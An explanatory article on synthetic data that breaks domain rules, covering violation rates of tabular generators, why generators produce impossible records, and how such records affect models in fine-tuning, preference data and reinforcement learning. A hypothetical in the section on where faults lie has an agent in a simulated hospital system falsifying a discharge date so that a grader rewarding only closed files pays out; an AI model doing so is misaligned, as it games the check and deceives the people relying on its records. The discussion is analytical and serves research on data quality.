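# Synthetic data that breaks domain rules, and its effects on AI safety training

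## What makes a synthetic record invalid?

Synthetic data is produced by a program or model, called a generator, rather than recorded from the world. Examples include a table of invented hospital patients and a conversation that one chatbot writes to train another. GovTech Singapore's *What is Synthetic Data?* explains that generators aim to replicate the statistical properties of real data, such as its distributions and correlations. A dataset can come close to matching those properties as a whole and still contain records that make no sense, such as one in which a patient goes home before the date of admission or a parcel arrives before the customer orders it. Such records matter for AI safety because developers use synthetic data both to train language models to behave well and to test whether they do.

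### Where synthetic data enters safety training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the simplest form, each example pairs a context x (the instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents) with a target answer y. Training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the target given the context. This trains the model to produce y given x, but does not directly train it to produce x.

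According to Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), the standard approach to safety training is to fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the behaviour described in a developer's written specification. Models now write many of these demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude drafts a message from a user with an ethical dilemma, revises and answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit the company's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic also trains on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. For some models, it used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means.

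Each preference record contains two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Fine-tuning then makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had a small model answer each prompt twice. A second model compared the two answers 32 times, and the majority vote became the label. A pair on general helpfulness cost about one cent, compared with an estimated $1.30 for human annotation. A similar pipeline can produce safety pairs. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), one model sorts answers into safe and unsafe and another scores them. The best-scoring safe answer becomes the preferred one, and the worst-scoring unsafe answer becomes the rejected one.

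In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in an environment, such as a simulated office with software tools, and a grader assigns a reward. Training then makes rewarded behavior more likely. A generator may produce the task, the tools, the grader, or all three.

A red-team corpus is a collection of adversarial prompts or scenarios that developers use to attack a model or to train it to withstand attack. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the WildJailbreak corpus as a set of harmful and benign requests written by GPT-4, each in a plain and an adversarial version. Such material is easy to reuse for other purposes. *Multi-SFT* (2026) turned harmful red-team prompts into fine-tuning examples by attaching safe answers, and *Baszta* (2026) added 540 generated Polish prompts about crime and self-harm to the training data of a safety classifier.

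Finally, evaluation sets are the tasks or scenarios on which developers measure a model's ability or conduct. Important judgments depend on them. In the September 2026 system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists automated evaluations and expert red teaming among the evidence for its risk findings, and input from outside testers contributes to the decision to launch.

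Outsiders can see little of this data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its template for training-data summaries lists synthetic data among the sources that developers must disclose. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports synthetic text and images, some of them from models the company has never put on the market. Synthetic data also enters training sets without being disclosed. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to write training material.

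### Domain rules and the violation rate

A domain rule is a condition that every possible record in a field must meet, in a form that somebody can check. Zhao, Guan and Liu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents*, treat a rule as a yes-or-no function c. It takes one record x and returns 1 if the record satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. A record that gets a 0 from any rule is domain-invalid. Their running example is a table of online orders, with rules from three families:

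- Equations tie numbers together exactly. The subtotal must equal the unit price times the quantity.
- Linear inequalities put numbers in order or set bounds on them. The delivery time must be no earlier than the order time.
- Logical dependencies limit which categories can occur together. A ZIP code determines the state, and a paid order for a digital product can go out by email, download or in-app delivery, but not by courier.

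Zhao and colleagues consider only rules that compare two or more columns within a single record, so these families leave out formatting rules and rules that span several records. For example, two records that place different patients in the same hospital bed at the same hour would both pass, because each is valid by itself.

Given a rule set C and a dataset of M generated records, the violation rate is

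violation rate = (number of records x with c(x) = 0 for at least one rule c in C) / M

Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, report the share of records that break at least one rule alongside two related measures: the share of rules that the dataset breaks at least once, and the share of records that break a given rule, averaged over the rules. These measures can differ a lot. For example, if 2% of records break each of ten rules, the share of records that break at least one rule is about 18% when the failures are independent, but only 2% when the same records break every rule.

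Adding a rule can raise the violation rate but never lower it, so a rate means little without its rule set. A rate of zero means only that no record broke the rules someone had written down. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of raw output, the average rate for a single family ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

### Rules for text

Most safety data is text, and checking text against a rule usually requires extracting the facts first. Tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software, are easier to check because the software's interface defines the rules. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) accepts a call only if the function exists, the arguments match the defined ones, no required argument is missing, and every value has the right data type.

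A call can pass all of those checks and still be impossible. *SimCRAFT* (2026), on agents that work with satellite images, adds a check for requests such as a near-infrared measurement from a product that has no near-infrared band. Uncaught errors like this "poison the training target". *GenesisFunc* (2026) checks the whole conversation, so the assistant's summary may contain only values that a tool returned.

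Rule violations are harder to detect in clinical text. If a nurse in a synthetic dialogue draws a 50 ml dose from a single 10 ml vial, the event is impossible, but a checker has to find both volumes and work out that they belong to the same vial. Researchers often have another model grade the text instead. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) used a model to score notes from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions, including separate scores for internal consistency, temporal consistency and clinical plausibility. The synthetic notes came closer to real ones on structure and timing than on clinical realism. These scores are useful, but researchers cannot convert them into a violation rate.

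Not every error in a synthetic note breaks a domain rule. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) found mostly misread clinical context, along with temporal confusion, measurement errors and fabricated claims. Temporal confusion may well break a rule by putting a discharge before an admission, but a fabricated claim may describe an everyday hospital event and break none.

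Test scenarios can also contradict themselves, for instance when two emails in an agent's inbox place the same engineer in London and San Francisco at the same hour. Fiction only has to respect its own premises, so a story about a starship can be valid even though starships don't exist. The story becomes invalid if the captain dies in one scene and gives orders in the next with no explanation.

### Impossible, absent, improbable, false, harmful

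Statisticians who build synthetic populations call impossible combinations structural zeros, because the matching cell in a table of counts has to stay at zero. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives the example of a three-year-old at secondary school. It contrasts structural zeros with random zeros, which are combinations that could have occurred but do not appear in the data. A good generator keeps the structural zeros at zero and fills in some of the random ones.

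A combination of attributes can be absent from a dataset and still be possible, so treating absence as impossibility can exclude valid records. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025) compared a sample with the population behind it and found 30,820 distinct combinations of attributes in the sample against 264,005 in the population, or 11.67%. The combinations in the sample covered 56.35% of the population's records, so a checker that rejected every unseen combination would have rejected about 44% of them. Even a complete population can lack combinations that are possible. For example, a town may have no widowed dentist aged 34, but one could move there.

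The same problem affects rules that a program infers from data. Zhao and colleagues keep a candidate rule if at most 0.5% of the real records in its scope break it. They state that this shows the rule is consistent with the data, not that it is correct.

Improbable records can still be valid. Stoian and colleagues mention extreme but valid laboratory values from patients with rare physiological responses. A checker that discards whatever looks unlikely will discard these patients' records. The boundary between improbable and impossible is not always sharp. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) notes that "impossible" combinations are sometimes just very unlikely ones that the modeller has decided to exclude, and the three-year-old at secondary school is arguably an example.

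Data is false when it doesn't match the facts. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between a stored value and the real thing it should represent. It treats outliers and some rule violations only as indicators of error that call for judgement. A real patient's record can break a domain rule because a clerk swapped a minimum and a maximum, in which case the entry is wrong about that patient. A synthetic record describes no real patient, so it can be impossible but cannot misreport anybody. Synthetic data can still contain false general claims, such as that a drug treats a disease when it does not, and answers that misstate the document the model was given.

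Whether a record is harmful is separate from whether it is true or possible. Accurate instructions for making a poison are true, possible and harmful, while a record of a parcel arriving before it was ordered is impossible but harmless. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician audited 60 items of medical training data and flagged unsafe recommendations in four, separately from factual errors in six and ambiguous questions in ten.

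### Rules and norms

The word "rule" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In *Verbalizing Business Rules (Part 16)*, the data modeller Halpin distinguishes necessities, which nothing can violate even in principle, from obligations, which people can violate but ought not to. For example, it is a necessity that each employee was born on at most one date, and an obligation that nobody smokes in the office. *Note for Rule* (2015), from the standards body Object Management Group (OMG), makes the same distinction between definitional rules, about what is always or never the case, and behavioural rules, about what people must or must not do.

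Halpin concludes that software should never accept a state that violates a necessity. If a state violates an obligation, however, the software has to accept it, because the violation is a fact worth knowing, and then take some remedial action.

A domain rule in this sense states a necessity, such as "Discharge cannot precede admission." An obligation, such as "A doctor must review the patient's medicines before discharge", is better called a norm. If a patient goes home without that review, the norm has been broken, but the record of the discharge is still valid. Such a record may be valuable for safety training, since a model needs examples of misconduct to learn to recognise it. It is often unclear from a rule's wording which kind it is. "No patient receives more than 10 ml" may describe the capacity of the only vial on the ward or the hospital's dosing policy, and a larger dose is impossible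 only in the first case. Data-quality work does not always distinguish the two either. Bhadauria and colleagues include legal rule violations among their error types, although a database can correctly record an illegal act.

A model that trains on impossible dates may learn something wrong about hospital records. The worry that invalid data also teaches it to treat rules it is obliged to follow as optional is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

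### Where in a training example the fault can lie

A record with an admission on 14 March and a discharge on 9 March of the same year can have quite different effects depending on where it appears in a training example.

Suppose first that the invalid record is in the context, and the prompt asks how long the patient stayed. If the target answer is that the two dates conflict and somebody should check them, the model learns a good habit even though the record is invalid. If the target is "five days", the model learns to ignore the contradiction. Neither case directly trains the model to write such records, since the loss covers only the answer.

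When an impossible record is itself the training target, each pass over the example makes the model more likely to produce that record. For example, the context might contain correct notes (admitted on the 9th, home on the 14th) and a request to turn them into a structured record, while the target swaps the two dates.

In preference data, the impossible record can be harmless, or even helpful, as the rejected answer beside a correct one. It becomes a problem if the labels are reversed and it is marked as the preferred answer. Repeated voting may not prevent this. The labelling model that Banerjee and colleagues used agreed with its own majority verdict in 91.9% of votes on helpfulness, but they point out that such stability does not show that a judge reflects human preferences. A judge that overlooks dates can overlook them in all 32 of 32 votes. The reward in reinforcement learning has the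 same weakness, because a grader that tests only whether both date fields contain a date will give the impossible record full reward.

Finally, an invalid record can appear in the task environment. For example, a simulated hospital system might contain a file with a discharge date before the admission date. The system's tool refuses to close such files, but the agent is told to close this one without changing any dates. The agent cannot complete the task using permitted actions, so it can either report the problem or falsify a date. If the grader rewards only closed files, it will reward the agent for falsifying the date.

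Developers test for broken environments. *FinToolSyn* (2026) checks that each generated tool has a readable definition and returns a valid response, and gives the model up to three attempts to repair an ill-formed tool. *Emerging from Ground* (2026) runs candidate calls in a working environment, because a language model's simulation of a tool can distort how the tool behaves. Both methods would catch a tool that fails to run. The hospital's closing tool runs as designed, so a check on the tool alone would miss the fault, which lies in the combination of record, tool and instruction. An error message also doesn't prove that an environment is faulty. *SimCRAFT* deliberately injects recoverable errors, such as too much cloud in an image, so that the model learns to correct itself and try again.

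## How often do generators break domain rules, and why?

Most measured violation rates come from tabular data, because checking a rule about two columns takes one line of code. The rates depend as much on the generator and the data as on the rules.

### Violation rates in tables

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, trained five generators on six real datasets and counted the synthetic records that broke at least one rule. Three of the generators, WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN, are generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces records and another learns to tell them from real ones. TVAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress records into short codes and rebuild them, then generates new records by decoding random codes. GOGGLE learns a graph of which columns depend on which. Each dataset came with 4 to 31 rules, all linear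 inequalities, such as "the maximum haemoglobin level is at least the minimum".

On the easiest dataset, between 3.0% and 11.1% of records were invalid. On WiDS, a dataset of intensive-care records, the rate was 78.2% for GOGGLE and above 95% for each of the other four generators. More than half the records were invalid in 16 of the 30 pairings of generator and dataset. The rules alone do not explain these rates, since on the loan dataset LCLD, 3.9% of TVAE's records and 100% of WGAN's were invalid under the same rules.

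Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, tested the same five generators on five datasets with more complex rules, including either/or conditions. In 13 of the 25 pairings of generator and dataset, more than half the records were invalid. On a dataset of house prices, all five generators produced only invalid records. One rule for that dataset is that a home in ZIP code 98004 or 98005 costs more than $400,000. A cheaper home there is unlikely but possible, so some of the records counted as violations may only be improbable. Without the house-price dataset, more than half the records were invalid in 8 of 20 pairings.

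Medical coding gives a cleaner test. Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, trained generators on a million cases from Germany's cancer registries. Each case has a full diagnosis code and, in a separate column, a three-digit code that must match the start of the full one. The researchers also checked that cancers of the genital organs went with a possible sex, and that the patient's age was within the range in the real data for that diagnosis. They tuned every generator except GReaT over 250 trials, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the failures. These are the shares of synthetic records that broke each rule:

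| Generator | Codes do not match | Cancer does not fit sex | Age outside observed range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GReaT | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PrivSyn | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| TabDDPM | 1.07% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| TVAE | 21.13% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| TableDiffusion | 24.93% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| CTGAN | 46.41% | 0.57% | 0.03% |
| PGM | 93.48% | 7.97% | 0.06% |

Six of the seven generators produced mismatched codes. GReaT, a fine-tuned language model, produced none, but it needs so much computing that it generated only 10,000 rows, compared with a million for the others. Those rows contained 73% of the pairs of values in the real data, compared with 94% for PrivSyn. GReaT may have produced no mismatches partly because it avoids rare combinations, but a sample that small would miss some of them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much this explains.

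Escudié and colleagues report that violations rise with the number of possible combinations, in line with an Ottawa study of hallucinated health records. But most of the generators broke the age rule less often than the sex rule, even though the age rule covers more combinations (1,944 against 216). The share of combinations that a rule forbids probably matters too. Only 556 of the 60,048 ways to pair a full code with a short one occur in the real data, so a random pairing is almost certain to be wrong.

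Two papers tested the same rule on the Adult census table. The table records each person's education as both a label and a number, and the rule is that each of the 16 labels goes with exactly one number. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis Without Training*, generated 32,561 rows with each of three trained generators. TabTreeFormer broke the rule in 61.1% of rows, TabDiff in 0.19%, and REaLTabFormer in 0.009% (three rows). Xu, Yousuf and colleagues (2024), in *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, found violation rates of 83.9% for CTGAN, 19.1% for CopulaGAN, and a little over 1% for both TabSyn and GReaT. The newer generators mostly do better, but TabTreeFormer is an exception.

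Very low violation rates can be hard to interpret when the rule is imprecise. *TabSCM* (2026) includes a check that each home in a California housing dataset lies inside the state. The real data failed it in 2.24% of rows, which the paper attributes to a border map from a separate source. A synthetic table that fails this check in 2% of rows may therefore have nothing wrong with it.

### Why a close fit still leaves impossible records

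Many generators learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training raises the probability q(x) that the generator gives to each real record x. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution p and the generator's distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

An impossible record has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to this sum. It matters only indirectly, because probabilities add up to 1 and any probability the generator puts on impossible records is missing from the valid ones. Suppose a generator puts a share ε of its probability on impossible records and is otherwise perfect, so that q(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) for every valid record. The divergence is then −log(1 − ε), which is about 0.02 when ε is 2%. An increase of 0.02 is easy to overlook when even a perfect generator has a loss of about 20.8 per record, as it does on a table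 with ten independent columns of eight equally likely values.

The opposite error, giving zero probability to a record that appears in the real data, makes the loss infinite. Training therefore tends to produce generators that spread their probability too widely rather than too narrowly. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ε would still go to zero, but training pushes it there only weakly.

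In a generative adversarial network, a second network learns to tell generated records from real ones. It receives impossible records during training and can mark them as fake, but it has to learn the rule from the data. WGAN also measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it has to move. A record whose maximum haemoglobin level is slightly below its minimum needs only a small correction, so it adds little to the measured error, even though it breaks the rule just as a large error would.

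Sharp boundaries make this worse. Many of these generators turn random noise into records through a continuous function, which tends to blur edges, and this does the most damage where real records lie right on the boundary. For example, a patient whose haemoglobin was measured only once has the same maximum and minimum level. If a generator gets both values nearly right, with errors equally likely in either direction, the maximum will be below the minimum about half the time. For a patient with ten different tests, each done once, at least one pair will be the wrong way round 99.9% of the time if the errors are independent. This may partly explain the very high rates on WiDS.

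Equations are even stricter. If a generator draws price, quantity and subtotal from a smooth joint density, the probability that the subtotal exactly equals price times quantity is zero, so a checker has to allow some tolerance, as Zhao and colleagues do for the equations in their online-order example.

Either/or rules can split the valid region into separate pieces, as Stoian and Giunchiglia point out. Suppose a value must be at most 2 or at least 5. A continuous function that turns an unbroken range of noise into values on both sides of that gap must also produce some invalid values between 2 and 5.

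The shape of a rule's boundary seems to affect how often generators break the rule. Xu and colleagues generated rows with a latitude, a longitude and a US state, and checked whether the coordinates were in that state. GReaT's violation rate was 0.5% for Colorado, which is nearly rectangular, and 22.3% for West Virginia, which has a very irregular border. TabSyn's violation rates followed this pattern less closely, with 18.4% for Kansas, which also has a simple shape.

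### Column order and missing dependencies

A language model writes a table row as text, one column after another. The probability of the whole row is the product of the probabilities of each column given the earlier ones:

p(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

In principle this works in any order, but some orders are much easier to learn. In a table of US states and their official birds, a model that writes the state first has only one possible bird to recall. A model that writes the bird first has to split its probability among all the states that share that bird, in the right proportions, and then keep the remaining columns consistent with the state it picks.

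GReaT shuffles the columns at random during fine-tuning. The 15 columns of the Adult table have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so fine-tuning covers only a tiny fraction of them. When Xu and colleagues used a single order based on the dependencies between columns, with the same fine-tuning settings, the violation rate for state coordinates fell from 8.2% to 2.9%. Column order therefore explains a good part of the problem, but not all of it. These models were also small. REaLTabFormer also uses a language model to write rows, and it made only three mistakes on Adult, so the approach can work.

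Lin (2025) found in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* that large commercial language models produced reliable health records with a few columns but lost realistic correlations as the number of columns grew.

The simplest reason a generator breaks domain rules is that it doesn't model how variables depend on each other. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), which tests software for clinical risk scores, uses 1,200 synthetic cases whose characteristics a program drew independently. The researchers flagged 12 as implausible, including patients with established atherosclerotic disease and no risk factors. Those 12 are improbable rather than impossible, but independent draws will produce impossible combinations just as readily.

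### Many rules, small failure rates

A generator can do well on each rule and still produce a poor dataset. If a record has to satisfy k rules, and each fails independently with probability p, then the chance that the record is invalid is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a generator must follow 30 rules and breaks each one independently in 2% of records, about 45% of records will break at least one rule (1 − 0.98³⁰). To keep the share of invalid records below 5%, it could break each rule in only about 0.17% of records.

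The 45% is only an illustration, because failures are rarely independent. The actual rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the failures overlap completely, to 60%, if they never overlap. Even the lower rates in the cancer-registry table would be more worrying with 30 such rules instead of three.

### Why fidelity scores miss the problem

Researchers usually judge synthetic tables by how closely they resemble real ones. Two common scores are Shape, which compares the distribution of each column, and Trend, which compares the relationships between pairs of columns. Both run from 0 to 1 (best). On the Adult table, TabTreeFormer and TabDiff had nearly the same Trend scores, 0.972 and 0.973, but 61.1% of TabTreeFormer's rows were invalid, compared with 0.19% of TabDiff's. REaLTabFormer had only three invalid rows but scored lower, at 0.930. Zhao, Raheem and colleagues conclude that such scores don't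 detect violations of hard rules.

One reason is that two columns can be strongly related even when their values are paired incorrectly. If a generator added one to every education number, every row would break the rule that matches numbers to education labels, but the correlation between the education number and any other column would stay the same. Counting the distinct pairs of label and number can also miss incorrect pairings. TabTreeFormer produced 16 distinct pairs, the correct total, but many of its rows had the wrong number for their label.

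Averaging also hides violations. The ten columns in the cancer-registry data form 45 pairs, so a pair that is wrong in 93% of records adds only about two percentage points to an average over all pairs. PGM matched the frequencies in each column almost perfectly. When Escudié and colleagues ranked the seven generators by average error on pairs, PGM came fourth and GReaT last, although PGM had by far the most violations and GReaT had none.

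Another common test is to train a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones. On the table of state coordinates, Xu and colleagues found that a classifier tested on TabSyn's records was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet 21.5% of those records had coordinates outside the state they listed. Labelling every record with such a mismatch synthetic and everything else real would have been right about 61% of the time, so the classifier had evidently not learned the rule that coordinates must fall within the listed state.

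Prediction tests can also miss rule violations. In "train on synthetic, test on real", researchers train a model on synthetic records and measure how well it predicts one column of real ones. This shows whether the data is useful for that prediction, but the model may not need the columns that contain the violations. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) reached 99.99% accuracy after training on TabSyn's location records, compared with 99.95% after training on the real ones.

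Statistical similarity and prediction are still the standard tests. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) cite a review in which more than 80% of studies of synthetic health data relied mainly on them. They then trained four generators on a simulated cohort of 50,000 people whose underlying structure they knew. All four matched the overall distributions, but none preserved subgroups, effect sizes and dependencies together. A risk model trained on the output of one generator, WGAN-GP, was slightly better calibrated on the whole population than a model trained on the original data, but it was worse within every band of social disadvantage, by a factor of roughly two to six. Kuo and colleagues measured distorted relationships rather than broken rules, but a good overall score can hide either fault.

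### Dialogues, tool calls and policy scenarios

Comparable figures for text are scarce. The measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly count something close to domain violations rather than the violations themselves.

In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) checked synthetic dialogues for invented arguments, which are values in a tool call that neither the user nor an earlier call had supplied. More than half the dialogues from earlier pipelines contained at least one, compared with nearly 20% of those from their own pipeline. They attribute these to writing a whole dialogue in one pass, which leaves the model to work out where each value comes from as it goes. Earlier pipelines also tend to connect tools by matching the names of their inputs and outputs, so the number of a new support ticket can end up in a request to cancel a cinema ticket.

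Compounding could account for much of this. If a dialogue has 15 arguments and the model has a 5% chance of inventing each one, then 54% of dialogues will contain an invented argument. The people who measured these rates were comparing their own pipeline with its competitors. An invented argument also doesn't always make a record domain-invalid. A real assistant can make up a booking number, so a dialogue where one does could really happen, though it's a bad example to train on.

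*GenesisFunc* reports an error rate below 5% in its tool-use dialogues, but that is the rate after a rule-based checker and a model-based checker screened them, so it doesn't measure how often the generator makes mistakes.

When a language model checks the data, the measured rate depends heavily on which model is used. Two models judged the same 60 medical training items that the clinician audited for *MeditronFO*, and each found three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations the clinician had identified. On a separate sample of 200 synthetic patient vignettes, one model flagged 26% for a particular type of error and the other flagged 8%.

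There seems to be no published count of how many synthetic policy scenarios contradict themselves. The nearest figure comes from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which describes a benchmark that pairs records of an agent's actions with written policies and labels each pair as compliant or not. A language model helped to produce the labels. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with the original label in 89.8% of cases. This gives an idea of how often the labels are wrong, but not of how often the scenarios are impossible, since two annotators can agree on the label for a policy that contradicts itself.

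## How does an invalid record change the model trained on it?

When a generator is trained on real data, the loss penalizes it only slightly for inventing impossible records. Once such records are in the training data, the same loss rewards the model for reproducing them. How much this matters depends partly on whether the model generates records or only makes predictions from them.

### Copying in proportion

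Suppose that, in a given context x, a share ε(x) of the target answers is invalid. The targets then follow a mixture:

r(y | x) = (1 − ε(x)) · v(y | x) + ε(x) · w(y | x)

Here v is the distribution of valid answers and w is the distribution of invalid ones. The loss is the average of −log π(y | x), whether y is valid or invalid. It is lowest when π equals r, so a perfectly fitted model gives an invalid answer with probability ε(x), the same share as in its data.

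How often a model breaks a rule in a given context depends on the share of invalid training records in that context, which can be far from the overall violation rate. Suppose 2% of a hospital's synthetic records have swapped dates, and all of these records are for transferred patients, who make up 4% of the dataset. The model learns to swap the dates for half of the transferred patients and for nobody else.

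The sampling temperature also affects how often the model produces errors. Developers often sample at a temperature T below 1, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In a choice between one valid and one invalid option, T = 0.5 cuts a 10% chance of the invalid one to 1.2%, but raises a 60% chance to 69%. A low temperature therefore makes errors rarer in contexts where the valid option is more likely, and more common where the invalid option is more likely.

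Exact copying is the ideal case, with unlimited data, a flexible model and training that runs to completion. Fine-tuning is usually short and starts from a model already trained on a lot of other data, so the resulting behaviour tends to fall between the model's old behaviour and the patterns in the new data. No published experiment seems to have trained language models on known shares of domain-invalid records and then counted how many such records the models produced.

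### From one model to the next

If a model's output trains a successor, the successor inherits its errors and adds its own. Suppose each model copies the invalid share of its training data and also spoils a fraction δ of the records that would have been valid. If a share s of the data comes from the previous model, whose violation rate is e, and the rest is real and valid, the next model's rate is

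e′ = s·e + δ(1 − s·e)

If δ is 2%, the rate settles at about 4% when half the data is synthetic and about 17% when 90% is. With no real data, it keeps rising, to 18% after ten generations and eventually toward 100%.

Experiments with images are consistent with this arithmetic. In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) trained image generators on real photographs of flowers and then repeatedly on their own output. The generated images drifted away from the real ones, and classifiers trained on the generated images got worse at recognising real flowers. They attribute this to maximum-likelihood training, which makes a model give high probability to whatever the synthetic data contains and low probability to the real cases it leaves out. They measured how far the generated images were from real ones, but did not count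 how many were impossible.

Training a model on its own text does not always harm it. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small language models write about 5 million tokens (word fragments) without a prompt, then fine-tuned each model on its own text without filtering out errors. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved at reasoning, maths and code, although one of its gains in maths soon faded. LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve at maths and got worse at code. Text from a larger and more capable model helped Qwen2.5-0.5B less than its own text did. The researchers measured test scores rather than errors in the output, so a fine-tuned model could have learned mistakes from the text and still scored higher.

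### Predictions from records that match nobody

The best test of harm to accuracy is *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (El Emam, 2025), from the University of Ottawa. El Emam made 6,354 variants of 12 large health datasets. Each variant had a core set of columns and a different selection of extra ones. He then trained seven generators on each variant, for a total of 44,478. A synthetic record counted as a hallucination if it matched no record in the population from which the training sample was drawn. The median hallucination rate was 99.1%.

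El Emam then trained two kinds of model, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

The hallucination rate made little difference. With boosted trees, it had a statistically significant effect for only one of the seven generators, CTGAN, where the AUROC fell by 0.0002 per percentage point. At that rate, going from 0% to 100% unmatched records would lower the AUROC by about 0.02. The paper's abstract omits "per percentage point", which makes the effect easy to misread. With the neural network, the effect was significant for two generators and about half as large.

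These estimates cover only 8,766 of the trained generators, about a fifth, because for the rest the hallucination rate varied too little within a dataset to reveal a trend. Only 32 of those covered were normalizing flows, one type of generator. Their estimated loss was 0.16 across the full range, but the uncertainty ran from a loss of 0.38 to a gain of 0.06, so a large effect is still possible.

A bigger limitation is that some of the unmatched records are possible. El Emam contrasts a record of a woman with prostate cancer, which is impossible, with one of a man with breast cancer, which is possible but may be missing from a particular population. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of impossible records.

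The design also made a weak effect likely, because the variants differed in the columns added to the core, while the prediction task was defined on the core. Extra columns make an exact match harder even if the generator handles the core columns as well as before. El Emam similarly suggests that most mismatches may involve columns unrelated to the outcome, or categories too rare to affect the score.

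An impossible value is more likely to do damage in a column that the predictor relies on. For example, if a decision tree groups all hospital stays shorter than one day, a synthetic patient with a stay of minus five days lands in the same group as real day patients. If the generator gave that synthetic patient the outcome of someone seriously ill, the predicted risk for real day patients goes up.

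Models trained on synthetic data still often did worse than those trained on real data. With boosted trees, the median loss in AUROC was more than 0.1 in seven of the 12 datasets. On California hospital discharges, for example, the median score fell from 0.810 to 0.666. The neural network lost no more than 0.034 in ten datasets, but 0.110 and 0.192 in the other two. The hallucination rate did not capture whatever in the synthetic data caused these losses. Distorted relationships between columns, like those Kuo and colleagues found, are one plausible cause. Broken rules may be another, since building rules into generators has improved accuracy in some tests.

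### Wrong answers and scrambled reasoning

Language models give mixed results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 long maths solutions written by another model. They then repeated the training with solutions that were wrong or that they had deliberately damaged. These are the average scores on four maths benchmarks:

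| Training solutions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

A model trained only on solutions with wrong answers kept about two-thirds of the improvement. Even with 70% of the digits replaced, it kept more than half.

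The mixture account helps explain the collapse between 70% and 100%. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit is still the most likely one. It appears 37% of the time (30% left unchanged, plus 7% restored by chance), while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the data contains no arithmetic to learn.

But that account doesn't fully explain the results. A model that copied the 70% mixture faithfully and sampled without lowering the temperature would get 63% of its digits wrong and solve almost nothing. The actual model did better, either because the sampling favoured the most likely digits or, more probably, because short fine-tuning left most of its existing arithmetic intact.

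Random digits and shuffled steps both make a solution invalid, since "1 + 1 = 3" is as impossible as a calculation that uses a result before working it out. Shuffling seems to have done more harm because the model could already do arithmetic but was still learning how to organise a long solution, with checks and changes of direction. Formatting faults can do harm for the same reason. In *AgentMath* (2025), a model trained on 20,000 unrefined synthetic examples combining text and code scored 35.3% on a 2024 maths competition, which the paper attributes mainly to inconsistent formatting and code that would not run.

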